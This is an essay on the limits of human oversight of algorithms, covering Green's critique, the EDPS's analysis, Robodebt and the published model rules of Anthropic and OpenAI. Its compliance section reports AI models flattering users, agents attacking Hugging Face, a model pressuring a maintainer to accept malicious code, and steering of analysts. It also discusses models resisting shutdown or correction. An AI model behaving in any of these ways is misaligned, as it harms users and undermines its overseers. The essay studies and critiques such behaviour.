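In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the checking the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility when those algorithms do harm.

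Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and support any plan for human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process.

His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores, and some bail judges improved on an algorithm that was working properly. These exceptions still fit his proposal, because an agency with staff like the Allegheny workers could show that they catch errors. An agency whose staff approve everything would have to find another safeguard.

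The proposal would also have drawbacks. Because serious errors are rare in a good system, an agency might struggle to collect enough evidence before adopting it. A long approval process could delay an algorithm that outperforms the officials it would assist, as the bail algorithm outperformed most judges. Officials' unaided decisions should have to meet a similar standard, or the process will favour whatever an agency already does.

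The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reaches a conclusion close to Green's. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) rejects 12 common assumptions about oversight. Several are about the machine, such as that it will only meet conditions its designers expected and that it will hand over control when something unusual happens. Others are about the overseers, such as that they know when to intervene, have the authority to do so and want to protect the people affected.

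Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why that last assumption matters. Between 2016 and 2019, the system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and differences often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and the EDPS thinks they had the power and understanding to overrule the system. But managers set targets that rewarded staff for issuing more notices, and many processed them without a proper review.

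The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Giving such people more power to overrule a machine would not necessarily protect applicants from unfair decisions.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which the EDPS attributes partly to overreliance on automation, fit its argument less well than its other examples. By the EDPS's own account, the pilots had come to distrust a system that kept pushing the aircraft's nose down, and they struggled to override it because of poor training and information. Telling them to be more sceptical would therefore not have helped.

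The EDPS wants organisations to keep human oversight as one safeguard among several, not use it as an excuse to deploy a defective system. When staff rely heavily on a machine's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to assume that the machine is in effect making the decisions, and to protect people accordingly.

### What else a human decision can do

Green's criticism is strongest if oversight is meant to catch errors, but a human decision may have other purposes. Green himself cites Reuben Binns on individual justice, the idea that people deserve a decision on the merits of their own case, and Danielle Citron on due process. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want an official to listen to her, give reasons and take responsibility for the result, even if an algorithm would make the same number of mistakes.

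This reply justifies having a responsible person only if that person has some power over the decision. If the official can't understand or change it, the claimant has nobody useful to argue with, and the official may become the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes. Human prosecutors and courts did not protect the Horizon defendants, who lacked the information to challenge the evidence.

A right to challenge decisions can also improve accuracy, because it directs the reviewer to cases that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors she sees but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

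| | Errors among the cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews all 1,000 cases | 50 | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| She reviews only 100 appeals | 40 | 20 | about 1 | about 19 |

The second row assumes that 40 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 60 others. Reviewing a tenth of the cases does about three times as much good, even if she doesn't use the time she saves to examine each appeal more carefully.

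Appeals can't replace all other checks. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour, such as a bail algorithm's decision to release a dangerous defendant. People who don't know that a machine was involved, or can't wait for a correction, may not appeal either. The numbers also rest on the assumption that people can recognise when a decision about them is wrong, which is plausible for a false debt but less so for a medical diagnosis.

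### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it to train Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Claude should consider whether the person would endorse this reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who wants to become a better programmer needs a different kind of help.

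Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, offer balanced perspectives and express no more confidence than the evidence supports. It wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to stop, correct or retrain it. Claude may object openly or refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but should not resist through deception or sabotage.

In the late 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells models not to flatter users or agree just to please them, and to support users' relationships with other people instead of fostering dependence on the assistant. Models should express uncertainty when it matters to the user's decision. OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. Models should also stay within the limits their users set and not pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

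If models followed them perfectly, these rules would help with some of the failures in the chatbot experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants stopped saying "I don't know" when an AI gave them wrong answers about films. If the AI had said it didn't know, they would have had a good reason to say so too. But a rule to admit uncertainty doesn't protect people from mistakes that a model states with unwarranted confidence.

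The rule about dependence is hard to apply because a model in a single conversation has little way of knowing whether a user will later regret relying on it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had the assistant write everything finished quickly and learned little. Many people with a deadline would endorse that choice, even after thinking about it, but they might regret it a year later when they had to find an error in code they didn't understand.

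### Do the models comply?

A published rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, although this was already against the company's Model Spec. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later acknowledged that, before the release, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its other tests looked good and users who tried the model liked it, in effect deferring to these measurements over its testers' judgement.

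Capable models can break these rules in serious ways. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Most of that year's incidents happened in tests, so they don't show how often models break the rules when customers use them.

There is much less evidence on whether models protect users' independent judgement. Anthropic's trial shows that Claude Code could strongly influence data analysts when researchers instructed it to favour an option, but the trial does not show how much Claude Code steers people without such instructions. To test the rule about dependence, researchers would need to follow users for months and measure how well they worked alone and whether they caught the model's errors.

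### When both sides defer

If developers made every model accept correction, an overseer's stop button would always work, but that would not help her notice when she needed to press it.

In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, testers approved about 86% of the commands. An agent that obeyed every refusal but had no other safeguard would still have run the approved ones, so making it more obedient would achieve very little.

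A model's deference to its user can also make its agreement worthless as evidence. A doctor who is 60% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question might consult a model that is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of hers. If it agrees with her, she can reasonably become about 86% sure. But if the model repeats whatever answer she suggests, she should remain 60% sure. A doctor who doesn't know which kind of model she is using may become much more confident without being any more likely to be right.

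A better model would defer to people about what it is allowed to do, but not about what is true. It could tell the doctor that it disagrees with her, explain why, and still stop when she tells it to. Anthropic and OpenAI both want roughly this combination. The objection would give her a chance to discover a mistake, but she would still have to decide whether it was sound, because accepting every objection would be another way of deferring to the model.
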